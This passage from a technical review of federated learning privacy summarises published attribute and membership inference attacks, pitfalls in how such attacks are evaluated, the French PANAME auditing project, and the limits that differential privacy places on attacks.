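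Neural networks have no such formula, so the passive attacker uses the last model that the client returned. An active attacker isolates the client, as in Lyu and Chen's test, so that the client keeps fitting its own data. The attacker adjusts each weight with Adam, a common training algorithm, instead of sending back the same model. This speeds up the fitting and makes the attack harder to notice.

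In the main tests, clients trained a network with one hidden layer for 100 rounds, in batches of 32. The Medical dataset had 1,339 people divided between two clients. The model predicted their insurance charges, and the attacker inferred whether they smoked. On the two census datasets, the model predicted income and the attacker inferred gender. Income-L covers about 16,000 people in Louisiana, divided among ten clients. Income-A covers 332,900 people, divided among 51 clients, one for each state and Puerto Rico.

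| Attack | Income-L | Income-A | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, passive | 60.4% | 55.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient matching, 50 active rounds | 60.2% | 53.4% | 87.3% |
| Model-based, passive | 75.3% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Model-based, 10 active rounds | 82.0% | 63.5% | 95.9% |
| Model-based, 50 active rounds | 94.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| Model-based, with the optimal local model | 94.3% | 78.3% | 96.8% |

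After 50 active rounds, the attacker did as well as one who already had the optimal local model. On Income-A, the passive attack was less than six points better than random guessing, so nearly all the success came from tampering. Clients with less data were more exposed because their models overfit more easily. The passive model-based attack worked about as well when clients made more local passes, but passive matching did no better than random guessing at five passes.

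The Louisiana figures depend partly on how the researchers divided the data. They gave five clients mostly men with above-median incomes and women with below-median incomes, and the other five mostly the reverse. At the setting in the table, an attacker who knows which group a client belongs to can predict gender correctly from income alone for 90% of that client's records. Knowing the group could account for much of the 94.3%, but not all of it, because the active attack also beat matching by at least 30 points when the data were evenly mixed.

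About four in five people in the Medical dataset don't smoke, so gradient matching's 87.3% accuracy is only about seven points better than guessing that everyone is a non-smoker. An attacker could also learn from other insurance data that smokers have much higher charges.

The method fails for many classification models. In a logistic regression with a positive weight for the diagnosis, having the diagnosis always raises the predicted risk of death. Assuming that a patient has the diagnosis therefore improves the model's fit if the patient died and worsens it if the patient survived. As a result, the attacker assigns the diagnosis to everyone who died and to nobody else, regardless of the rest of their records. In preliminary tests by Diana and colleagues, gradient matching did better on classification than the model-based attack.

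### Reading a trait from a client's updates

An attacker needs no records from a client to infer a trait. In *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) adapted shadow training to infer each speaker's gender during federated training of a model that recognises emotions in speech. The attacker simulates the federation with public recordings of speakers whose gender is known, trains a neural network to predict gender from the simulated clients' updates, and applies it to a real client's update.

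The researchers used three collections of emotional speech, treating each in turn as the private data and giving the attacker the other two. Guessing gender at random would be right about half the time, since the genders were nearly balanced. Depending on the collection and the type of speech features, the attack was right in 73% to 97% of cases with FedSGD and 70% to 94% with FedAvg. The highest scores were for collections with only 10 or 12 speakers, whose recordings the researchers divided among many clients. On the collection with 91 speakers, the FedSGD range was 73% to 87%.

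Nearly all the information came from the first layer. In one FedAvg test, an attacker who used only that layer was 93.7% accurate, compared with 59.5% for the second layer and 51.3% for the last. This fits the fact that the first layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the client's own speech features.

In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models*, Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a passive attack could infer gender, age, accent, emotion and dysarthria (a speech disorder) from the weight changes of three speech-recognition models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and Whisper. The attack could reliably infer accents from all three. Traits that were rare or absent in the models' pretraining data were more exposed, plausibly because a model has to change more to handle an unfamiliar kind of speech.

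Movement data can reveal similar traits. Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel (2021), in *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, inferred gender with about 90% accuracy from the updates of a model that recognises activities such as walking and jogging. In their attack, an active server averaged only the women's models, sent the result to every client, and examined how each client's training changed it. The dataset had just 24 people, and the attacker trained its classifier on 80% of the updates. Jourdan and colleagues do not say whether updates from the same person could be in both the training and the test data. If they could, the classifier may partly have recognised individuals rather than inferring gender.

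Li and colleagues tested both attribute and property inference on gradients, but their attribute attack is closer to inferring a client's trait than a single record's, because each gradient came from a batch of 16 records that all had the same value of the sensitive field. The attacker knew none of the other fields. It trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on gradients from 1,000 shadow records, then combined the evidence from several rounds. For example, if men and women are equally common and the classifier gives a 70% chance in each of two rounds that the batch is from women, the combined chance is 84%, assuming the rounds provide independent evidence.

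| Data | Gender included in the records: AUC | Gender included: TPR at 1% FPR | Gender removed: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.999 | 98.2% | 0.992 |
| Health (insurance claims) | 0.812 | 16.1% | 0.829 |

Removing the gender field made almost no difference, since other fields are correlated with it. The lower scores on Health are probably due to the 18.9% of patients whose gender is listed as unknown, a category unrelated to the other fields. Larger batches made the attack more successful. These results are relevant to phones, where all the records belong to one person, but much less relevant to general hospitals, which have patients of both sexes.

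### A neuron that reveals a hidden field

An active server can recover one field of one record even if secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Nguyen and colleagues planted a neuron whose gradient was non-zero only if a client trained on the candidate record. *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, by Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, builds on this with an attack called AAI*, which also uses the sign of the gradient.

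The server knows the record's other fields and its label. It replaces the usual ReLU with an activation function called ELU, which has the following slope at input $x$:

$$\text{slope} = \begin{cases} 1 & x > 0 \\ a\,e^{x} & x \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

ELU normally has a positive $a$, but the server chooses a negative one. With $a = -1$, the slope is 1 at an input of 3, about −0.9 at −0.1, and almost zero at −10. The server trains the neuron so that the target record gives a positive input if the hidden field is 1 and a slightly negative input if it is 0, while all other records give a strongly negative input. A positive gradient then means the field is 1, a negative gradient means it is 0, and no gradient means nobody trained on the record. The gradient also depends on later layers, so the server has to keep those layers from reversing its sign.

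Gomes and colleagues planted one membership neuron for each possible value as a baseline, and guessed the value whose neuron responded. They tested both attacks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "young" or "big nose", and on COP-MODE, a set of about 65,000 decisions by 93 people on whether to grant permissions to phone apps. The models performed about equally well on training and test data, so the attacks could not rely on overfitting.

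The score was the AUC for false-positive rates up to 25%, scaled so that guessing gives 50%. On CelebA, AAI* reached about 80% or more for all six fields tested and above 90% for some, while the baseline was almost always close to guessing. AAI* did no better than chance on records outside the training data. On COP-MODE, it exceeded 70% for only a few fields. It did significantly better on members than on non-members for only one field, whether the request came at a weekend, and that difference was small.

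The neuron's selectivity is one likely cause of the difference. Almost no other records activated it on CelebA, but up to 3.5% did on COP-MODE, so in a large dataset hundreds of unrelated records could add to the same gradient. The attack also damages the global model. The CelebA models recovered fully with further training, but the COP-MODE models needed about ten rounds to recover on training data and recovered only partially on test data.

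### Is it just imputation?

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that many successful attacks reveal correlations in the population rather than anything about the training records. They trained networks on 50,000 records from each of two large datasets, US census data and Texas hospital patient data. The imputation attacker had no access to these networks, and used other records from the same population to train its own network to predict the hidden field from the known ones.

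Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with attacks that query the target model. The attack by Yeom and colleagues tries each possible value of the missing field, runs a membership test on each completed record, and picks the most common value among those that pass. Jayaraman and Evans also tried two other attacks. One picks the value that gives the model the highest confidence in the true outcome. The other multiplies that confidence by the value's probability from imputation and picks the value with the highest product.

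| Method | Census: gender | Census: race | Texas: gender | Texas: ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Membership test (Yeom and colleagues) | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Model confidence | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Confidence combined with imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The membership-based attack was worse than imputation in every column, and in three of them it was worse than always guessing the most common value. Confidence alone did poorly on race because it ignores how common each value is. Combining confidence with imputation gave the best results, but the model added only one to five percentage points. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that such attacks pose little risk beyond imputation when the attacker has plenty of data.

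They got a different result when the attacker had little data and could see inside the model. Their white-box attack uses a few complete records to find the ten neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with a sensitive value, such as Hispanic ethnicity, then ranks the candidates by how active those neurons are. The table gives the precision for the 100 highest-ranked Texas patients. For comparison, about 28% of patients overall are Hispanic.

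| Attacker's own records | Imputation | Best attack using queries | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the differences were within the margin of error. With 50, imputation was no better than picking patients at random, while half of the white-box attacker's choices were right. The attacker had learned about the population from the model, and this knowledge worked equally well on patients outside the training set. The white-box attack therefore succeeds when measured against imputation but has almost no attribute advantage.

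Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a privacy violation. It doesn't under Nasr and colleagues' definition of leakage, because the attacker could have learned the same thing from a model trained on other patients. Jayaraman and Evans reply that a correct inference can harm a person whether or not her record was in the training data. Both positions are reasonable, but they call for different remedies. A hospital can reduce the risk of this kind of inference by not releasing the model, but a patient can't protect herself from it by withholding her record.

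Federated studies differ in how well they address the objection:

| Study | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Chen | Imputation from 1,000 public records | Clear gain for clients with 50 or 100 records and full-batch steps; little or none with small batches or 1,000 records |
| Diana and colleagues | Neither imputation nor non-members | Undecided |
| Gomes and colleagues | Non-members | Passes on CelebA, barely on COP-MODE |
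| Feng and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Base rates | Well above guessing, with no other knowledge of the client |

Diana and colleagues' active attack on Income-A raised accuracy from about 56% to 78% by making each client's model overfit, which is some indirect evidence that it recovered details of individual records. By comparison, imputation predicted gender with only 59% accuracy in Jayaraman and Evans's census data, though the two datasets have different fields. Diana and colleagues' 96% accuracy for smoking is weaker evidence, since smoking is closely linked to medical charges.

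The objection has less force for client traits. An attacker who knows only that a phone took part in training has nothing to impute its owner's gender from, so any success above the base rate comes from the update. This is true even if the attack relies on general differences between men's and women's voices rather than on memorised recordings. Imputation becomes relevant again if the attacker knows more, such as the owner's name.

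### The link to membership inference

Any attribute attack can serve as a membership test. The attacker takes a complete record, hides one field, and uses the attribute attack to guess it. If the guess is right, the attacker labels the record a member. The test's true-positive rate is the attack's accuracy on members, and its false-positive rate is the attack's accuracy on non-members. The test's membership advantage therefore equals the attack's attribute advantage. So if no membership attack works, no attribute attack can do better on members than on non-members.

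The attack by Yeom and colleagues makes the opposite conversion, from membership inference to attribute inference, by running a membership test for each possible value of the unknown attribute. The test must be very precise, because Anna's record with the wrong diagnosis may differ from the real one in only one of twenty fields, and a model trained on the real record may have a low loss on both. A membership attack that easily separates Anna's record from those of strangers may therefore fail to separate it from an altered copy.

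Record-level differential privacy limits how much the output can depend on any one record, so it also limits the attribute advantage. A model can still learn that smokers have higher medical bills. Diana and colleagues tested their attacks on Medical with this defence at $\varepsilon = 1$. The passive model-based attack was still 94.2% accurate on one randomly chosen client, compared with 95.9% across all clients without the defence. If smoking were unrelated to the other fields, the guarantee would limit any attacker to about 88%, even one who knew that one person in five smokes. At least part of the attack's success must therefore come from correlations between smoking and the other fields, which record-level differential privacy isn't designed to hide. Passive gradient matching fell to 63.5%, well below the score for calling everyone a non-smoker.

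A privacy guarantee for single records also does little to protect a trait that all of a client's records share. Li and colleagues added noise with $\varepsilon = 96.9$ per step for each record in a batch of 16. An attacker who condensed the noisy gradients by a simple method learned nothing about gender, but one who used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, reached an AUC of 0.98. With 15 times as much noise ($\varepsilon = 6.46$), the AUC was still 0.70. Protection is weaker for a shared trait because the noise has to hide all 16 records at once, which makes the effective $\varepsilon$ up to 16 times as large.

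Repeated updates weaken the protection further. In the speech tests by Feng and colleagues, noise with $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ greatly reduced the success of an attacker who saw one update, but an attacker who combined several could infer gender again. At $\varepsilon \leq 10$ the attack failed, but the model also became much worse at recognising emotions. These tests used $\delta = 0.1$, compared with $10^{-5}$ in the tests by Li and colleagues, so the formal guarantee is weak even where the attack failed. To hide a speaker's gender, the guarantee would have to cover the client's whole contribution over all the rounds it joins.

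## How test data and baselines change the measured success

The measured success of a membership attack can vary widely between experiments. FedMIA, which compares a client's updates with those of the other clients, found 68.7% of members at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% in one study and 12.4% in another, though both studies used the same image collection and type of network.

A typical federated experiment has six steps:

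1. The tester splits a dataset into training records and records that no client will use.
2. The tester divides the training records among the clients.
3. The clients train the model for a set number of rounds.
4. The tester draws members from the target client's data, and non-members from the unused records, the other clients' data or both.
5. The attacker scores each of these records using whatever its position allows it to see.
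6. The tester turns the scores into metrics such as AUC or the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low FPR.

Choices at every step affect the result, and some of them do so without changing how much the training leaks.

### Duplicates in the split

If a dataset contains duplicates, the same record can end up among both the members and the non-members. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, built an attack that picked out one image among thousands after a single training step. Its failures were rare enough to lead them to discover duplicate images in CIFAR-100 and CelebA, two standard test datasets.

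If the non-members include a copy of a training image, an attack that recognises it scores a false positive even though the model was trained on that image. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows one false positive, so a single duplicate can be enough to reach the limit and lower the measured TPR. A duplicate within one client's training data raises the measured TPR, because the client trains on that image twice in every pass, which makes it easier to recognise than a typical record.

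### Dividing the data among clients

Most experiments create non-IID clients by drawing the share of each class in a client's data from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. A large value of its parameter $\beta$ gives all clients nearly the same mix of classes, while a small value gives each client a few dominant ones.

*United We Defend* includes results for FedMIA-II, the version based on gradient cosines, against ten undefended clients:

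| Dirichlet parameter $\beta$ | CIFAR-100: AUC | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: model accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even data | 0.83 | 12.64% | 46% | 0.54% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 26.51% | 47% | 4.73% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 58.57% | 45% | 47.18% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 76.01% | 38% | 31.16% |

On CIFAR-100, the attack found six times as many members with the most uneven data as with even data. The trend was less regular on CIFAR-10, where the TPR peaked at $\beta = 1$. Zhu and colleagues, who developed FedMIA, used the same type of network on CIFAR-100 and also found that attack success rose as the data became more uneven, from 68.7% with even data to 81.0% at $\beta = 1$ and 98.9% at $\beta = 0.1$.

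Some attacks became weaker when the data was uneven. FTA follows the slope of a record's loss or confidence over the rounds. On CIFAR-100, the confidence version had an AUC of 0.74 when the data was split evenly across clients, but 0.49, no better than guessing, at $\beta = 0.5$. In experiments by Mo and colleagues, where the attacker was a client, uneven data reduced the accuracy of a passive attack on Texas hospital records from 64.3% to 61.6%, and that of gradient ascent on CIFAR-10 from 72.7% to 61.0%. One likely reason for the difference is that these attacks test the global model, which mixes all the clients' classes, while FedMIA looks for differences between clients.

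### Training the target

An overtrained target makes an attack look stronger than it would be against a model fit to deploy. In *United We Defend*, the gap in loss between members and non-members widened markedly after about 60 rounds. The final model correctly classified only 46% of new CIFAR-100 images, compared with 82% for the DenseNet classifier that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that LiRA identified far fewer members when the target models were better trained. The effect is smaller on tables of simple records, where Pêra and colleagues found that attacks on even overfitted models did only slightly better than guessing.

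The two FedMIA studies differ in several ways, including the length of training, but both divided CIFAR-100 evenly among ten clients and trained a ResNet18.

| | Zhu and colleagues | *United We Defend* |
|---|---|---|
| Training rounds | 300 | 100 |
| Rounds the attack uses | All 300 | Every tenth, so 10 |
| Local passes over the data per round | 1 to 9 across the experiments | 1 |
| Members in the test | 5,000 | 5,000 |
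| Non-members from outside the federation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-members from other clients | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| FedMIA-II: TPR at 0.1% FPR | 68.74% | 12.36% |
| FedMIA-II: AUC | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FedMIA-I (loss): TPR at 0.1% FPR | 57.36% | 4.89% |
| Average cosine: TPR at 0.1% FPR | 44.02% | 6.44% |
| Loss series: TPR at 0.1% FPR | 16.82% | 10.52% |

If 1% of the candidates were members, 87% of those FedMIA-II labels as members would actually be members at the higher TPR, and 56% at the lower one. The AUC hardly reflects this difference.

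A mistake in the second study's version of FedMIA is unlikely to explain the drop, because the much simpler average-cosine attack lost even more of its success. The training schedule and the number of snapshots are more plausible causes, since FedMIA-II benefits from longer training and more local passes. Averaging over 300 rounds instead of 10 would also reduce random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$ (about 5.5) if the noise in different rounds were independent. The two tests differ less in their non-members, of which 82% come from other clients in one test and 90% in the other. Measuring how much each setting contributes would require runs that change one setting at a time.

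One attack's measured advantage over another can vary with the setting, even within one study. Zhu and colleagues describe FedMIA-II as twice as successful as the average-cosine attack at round 200 in their test of training length, but in their main results on CIFAR-100, it found only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many members.

### Two kinds of non-member

*United We Defend* divides non-members into records held by other clients and records held by no client. The shared model has learned from the other clients' records, so when data is spread evenly across clients and no defence is used, those records look much like members and are harder to reject than records from outside the federation.

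When a test mixes records from outside the federation with records from other clients, a single FPR can hide large differences between the two groups. With 1,000 outside records and 9,000 from other clients, an FPR of 0.1% means ten false positives. If all ten are outside records, the FPR for that group is 1%, ten times the reported rate.

The right mix of non-members depends on whose data define membership. For an outsider who has only the global model, the patients of every hospital in the federation are members. If the tester counted the other hospitals' patients as non-members in the mixed test above, an attack that perfectly recognised every record in the federation would have an AUC of only 0.55. It would distinguish members from the outside records, but not from the other hospitals' patients, who make up 90% of the non-members.

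The choice of non-members matters even more when only some clients protect themselves. Suppose two of ten hospitals use a defence that keeps the loss on their own patients at 2.0, close to the 2.1 for people outside the federation. The other eight train normally, and the loss on their patients falls to 1.2. The defence would appear to work in a test that uses only outside non-members. But an attacker comparing patients within the federation can take a high loss as a sign that someone is a patient of a defended hospital. *United We Defend* shows this pattern in the loss curves of partly defended federations.

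### Membership or class mix?

When clients hold different classes, an attacker may recognise a client's type of record instead of the records it trained on. Suppose 90% of Hospital A's patients have heart disease, compared with 10% of the non-members. An attacker who ignores the model and labels every heart patient a member has a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and an AUC of 0.90. To reach an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker would have to discard 99 of every 100 of those labels at random, which would reduce the TPR to 0.9%. A difference in class mix can therefore produce a high AUC even when the attacker has hardly any ability to identify individual members.

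Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the label alone is a strong baseline if a client holds only one class. The label alone is unlikely to explain the 76.01% in *United We Defend*. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so any one class can make up at most a tenth of a client's 5,000 members. The 1,000 outside non-members include about ten images of each class. Classifying every image of one class as a member would therefore use up the ten false positives allowed, for a TPR of about 10% at best. This calculation assumes that the tests on uneven data used the same numbers of records as the main test.

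The mix of classes in the test data can still raise the measured success of an attack that also uses the model. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 non-members belong to the target client's main classes, and the client's updates fit all other classes so badly that the attack never mistakes records from those classes for members. An overall FPR of 0.1% permits ten false positives, and all ten can then fall among the 500 records that are hard to tell from members. The FPR among those records is then 2%, and an attack finds more members at 2% than at 0.1%. The reported TPR would therefore rise even if the model leaked no more about any individual record.

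This explanation is an inference, since neither study reports results for non-members with the same class mix as the target client. Leakage may also have really increased, because a client's model can memorise its data more closely when there are few classes. A tester could separate the two effects by holding back a random tenth of each client's records before training and using these as non-members. Any remaining attack success would then have to come from the training.

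### Non-members from a different hospital

The same problem arises when clients differ in more than their labels. The clearest test is in *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups* (van Dartel, Damie and Hahn, 2025), which used the federated attack by Nasr and colleagues. Its Heart dataset has about 900 patients from hospitals in Long Beach, Cleveland, Switzerland and Hungary, and the model predicts heart disease. The attacker trained the attack on its own data and then classified equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time.

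| Attacker's data | Non-members | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random share of all hospitals | Random share of all hospitals | 51.56% |
| Another hospital | Target's hospital | 47.75% |
| Another hospital | 25% from a third hospital | 60.71% |
| Another hospital | 50% from a third hospital | 57.78% |
| Another hospital | 75% from a third hospital | 70.24% |
| Another hospital | All from a third hospital | 91.23% |

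The attack's accuracy rose from chance level to about 90% because the non-members came from a different source. The rise is uneven, with a small drop between 25% and 50%, as expected with such a small dataset. Van Dartel and colleagues suggest that such a test measures "distribution membership", or whether a record comes from the same population as the training data. An earlier study by Humphries and colleagues had reported accuracies of up to 90% with non-members from a third population.

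The attack was also less accurate when the attacker's data came from a different source than the target's. On records of about 650 pupils at two Portuguese schools, accuracy was 57.11% when all the data came from a random split. It fell to 50.30% when the attacker had data from one school and the target's and non-members' data came from the other. A hospital that attacks a partner with different patients may see a similar drop. Most published tests give the attacker data from the target's own distribution, so they may overstate how well an attack would work.

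Van Dartel and colleagues measure how much two datasets differ by replacing the records of each class with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. They calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, which is how far one would have to move the first distribution to turn it into the second, and average over the classes. For Heart, the distance was about $10^{41}$ between hospitals and $10^{10}$ between random shares. Random shares come from the same distribution, so their distance should be close to zero. The researchers attribute the excess to estimation from few records. With so few records, the distances can at most rank the splits.

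Like attribute inference, recognising a hospital's patients can harm them even if the model has memorised nothing about them, but success at this is a poor measure of how much training on their records adds to the risk.

### A baseline that never sees the model

A tester can check for such differences by trying to separate members from non-members without using the model. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, extended this idea from text to images, audio and video. They extract simple features from each record, such as the textures in an image, and train a basic classifier on records labelled as members or non-members. They use five-fold cross-validation, so each record is tested once, by a classifier trained on the other four-fifths of the data. If members and non-members come from the same distribution, the AUC should be about 0.5.

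They applied the baseline to benchmarks for attacks on language models and on models that combine text with images. These models were not federated.

| Benchmark | Best published attack: AUC | Baseline without the model: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| VL-MIA-Text, 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr (images) | 0.942 | 0.991 |
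| VL-MIA-DALL-E (images) | 0.840 | 0.999 |

In three of these five benchmarks, the baseline beat the best published attack, partly because some benchmarks use machine-generated images as non-members, and these are easy to distinguish from photographs. Differences in the dates of the records can have the same effect. LAION-MI, another image benchmark, was mostly unaffected. At an FPR of 1%, the baseline found 1.11% of its members, about as many as guessing would, and the best attack found 2.42%.

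The baseline learns from labelled examples, which many attacks don't have. A high baseline score therefore leaves open whether an attack exploited the same differences. If an attack beats the baseline, the whole gap may not be due to the model, since a better classifier might have found further differences in the data. Emelyanov and colleagues avoid the problem in their own experiments by splitting each dataset at random.

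A random split ensures a fair comparison only with outside records. When clients hold different kinds of data, the tester also needs a baseline that tries to tell the target client's records from those of other clients using only their features and labels. Like imputation in attribute inference, this baseline shows what an attacker could work out without the model. It would also help to interpret the attack by Knolle and colleagues on two chest X-ray models from different hospitals.

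### Choosing the round and the threshold

An attack measured over many rounds has many chances to score well by luck. Suppose an attack is no better than guessing, and the tester measures its accuracy on 100 members and 100 non-members after each of 100 rounds. The standard error in one round is about 3.5 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best round would average about 59% accuracy. Results from successive rounds are similar, so the real bias is smaller, but it always raises the attack's measured success.

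The results by Mo and colleagues and by Lyu and Chen are both biased because they come from the rounds where the attack worked best. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the rounds in a separate training run or fixing them before the test.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the true labels also inflates the measured accuracy. For a score unrelated to those labels, the best threshold on the same 200 records gives an accuracy of about 54% on average. As with the choice of round, the tester should set the threshold on other data and then report the actual FPR on the test records.

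### Audits for regulators

These choices now have legal consequences. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), a notice from the French data protection authority, the opinion finds that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, applies to many models trained on personal data because they can memorise it. To treat a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, a developer will very often have to show that it resists privacy attacks.

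The notice announced PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a software library for such tests. CNIL runs it with the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. The partners argue that the research is scattered, much of the published code is unsuitable for industry, and no standard exists for privacy tests. In its call for volunteers, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), CNIL planned trials from April to June 2026 and publication in the autumn. CNIL also asked volunteers whether they could supply shadow models and give access to internal values such as the loss or the gradients of the last layer.

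According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, the partners published the first version in December 2026, after about thirty companies had tried it. The library covers membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction. It guides an auditor through connecting a model, setting up the data, running attacks, calculating risk and writing a report. The partners caution that a negative result cannot definitively rule out leakage.

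A standard library makes the attacks easier to repeat, but the auditor still has to choose suitable data. Researchers are usually tempted to make an attack look strong. A developer who wants a model to count as anonymous has a reason to make it look weak, and could do so by giving the attacker data from the wrong population. The tools that Data Governance Signal describes connect to finished models, so a federation that passes such an audit would still need to test what its server can infer from the clients' updates.

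### Reporting checklist

- State what the attacker sees, and whether membership means one client's data or the whole federation's.
- Give the number of members, outside non-members and non-members from other clients, with a separate FPR for each kind of non-member.
- Describe how the clients' data differ. If they are uneven, include non-members held back from the target client's own data.
- Report how well a classifier separates members from non-members without the model, using features and labels.
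- Give the number of rounds, local passes and snapshots, and the model's accuracy on both training and new data.
- State where the attacker's own data come from and how closely they match the target's.
- Fix the round and threshold on separate data, and report the FPR that results.
- Remove duplicates across the split and between clients, or say how many remain.

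## Differential privacy: its limit on attacks and how it is audited

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A failed membership attack doesn't give the same assurance, because a different attack might succeed. To provide this protection, the server or the clients add random noise during training, which also makes the model less accurate.

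### The definition and the limit it sets

Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one unit of data, such as one patient's record. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The output is whatever the attacker may see, which could be the finished model or the noisy updates from every round.

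Now let $D$ contain Anna's record and let $D'$ be the same dataset without it. Let $S$ be all the outputs on which an attacker would call her a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) for Anna, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The outputs on which the attacker says "non-member" give another limit in the same way, which matters when $\varepsilon$ is large:

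$$\text{TPR} \leq 1 - \frac{1 - \text{FPR} - \delta}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The table applies both limits at an FPR of 0.1%, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The last column gives the precision at the TPR in the second column.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible TPR | Highest possible TPR for a single release with Gaussian noise | Precision if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% | 3% |
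| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 36% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 14% | 91% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 27 in 10,000 members, compared with 10 by guessing. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the definition of differential privacy allows an almost perfect attack.

The third column is lower because $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe Gaussian noise only roughly. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use a different measure, $\mu$. It means that telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a standard Gaussian from one shifted by $\mu$. The limit is then

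$$\text{TPR} \leq \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\big)$$

A single Gaussian release with $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ has a $\mu$ of about 2. Someone who knows only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ cannot use the tighter limit that $\mu$ gives.

The value of $\delta$ also matters, because an attack could identify a fraction $\delta$ of members without any false positives. This fraction is negligible when $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$, but it is one member in ten when $\delta$ is 0.1, the value Feng and colleagues used in their speech tests.

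The definition covers every pair of datasets, so the limit applies to the most vulnerable patient as well as the average one. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the training set. In a fair test with equal numbers of members and non-members, $\varepsilon = 1$ caps accuracy at 73%. The limit assumes that the two cases differ only in whether Anna's record is included. An attacker could exceed 73% if all the non-members came from a different hospital, as in one test by van Dartel and colleagues, because the noise does not hide which hospital the training data came from.

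### Clipping and noise

Noise can hide a contribution only if the contribution has a maximum size. The standard methods therefore clip each contribution $u_i$, which means shrinking it to length $C$ if it is longer. They then add Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$\tilde{u} = \sum_i u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

With $C = 1$, an update of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.8 stays the same. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ determines the strength of the guarantee. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for a single release with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, $\sigma = 4.22$ gives $\varepsilon = 1$, $\sigma = 1.54$ gives $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.54$ gives $\varepsilon = 10$.

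Each additional round reveals more about the same data, so the total $\varepsilon$ grows, roughly with the square root of the number of rounds (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022, *CANIFE*). Some calculations get a smaller $\varepsilon$ by assuming that the server picks clients independently at random in each round, which leaves the attacker unsure whether the target took part. Andrew and colleagues object that real federated systems cannot pick clients this way. The smaller $\varepsilon$ also does not apply to a client that joins every round, as a hospital might.

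### A record or a whole client

The guarantee protects either single records or whole clients, depending on what the contributions $u_i$ are. In DP-SGD, the private version of stochastic gradient descent, they are the gradients of single records, so the noise hides whether a client used a particular record. In DP-FedAvg, they are the clients' whole updates, so the noise hides whether a client took part at all. A client-level guarantee also covers each record the client holds, although $\varepsilon$ for replacing one record can be up to twice as high as for adding or removing a client.

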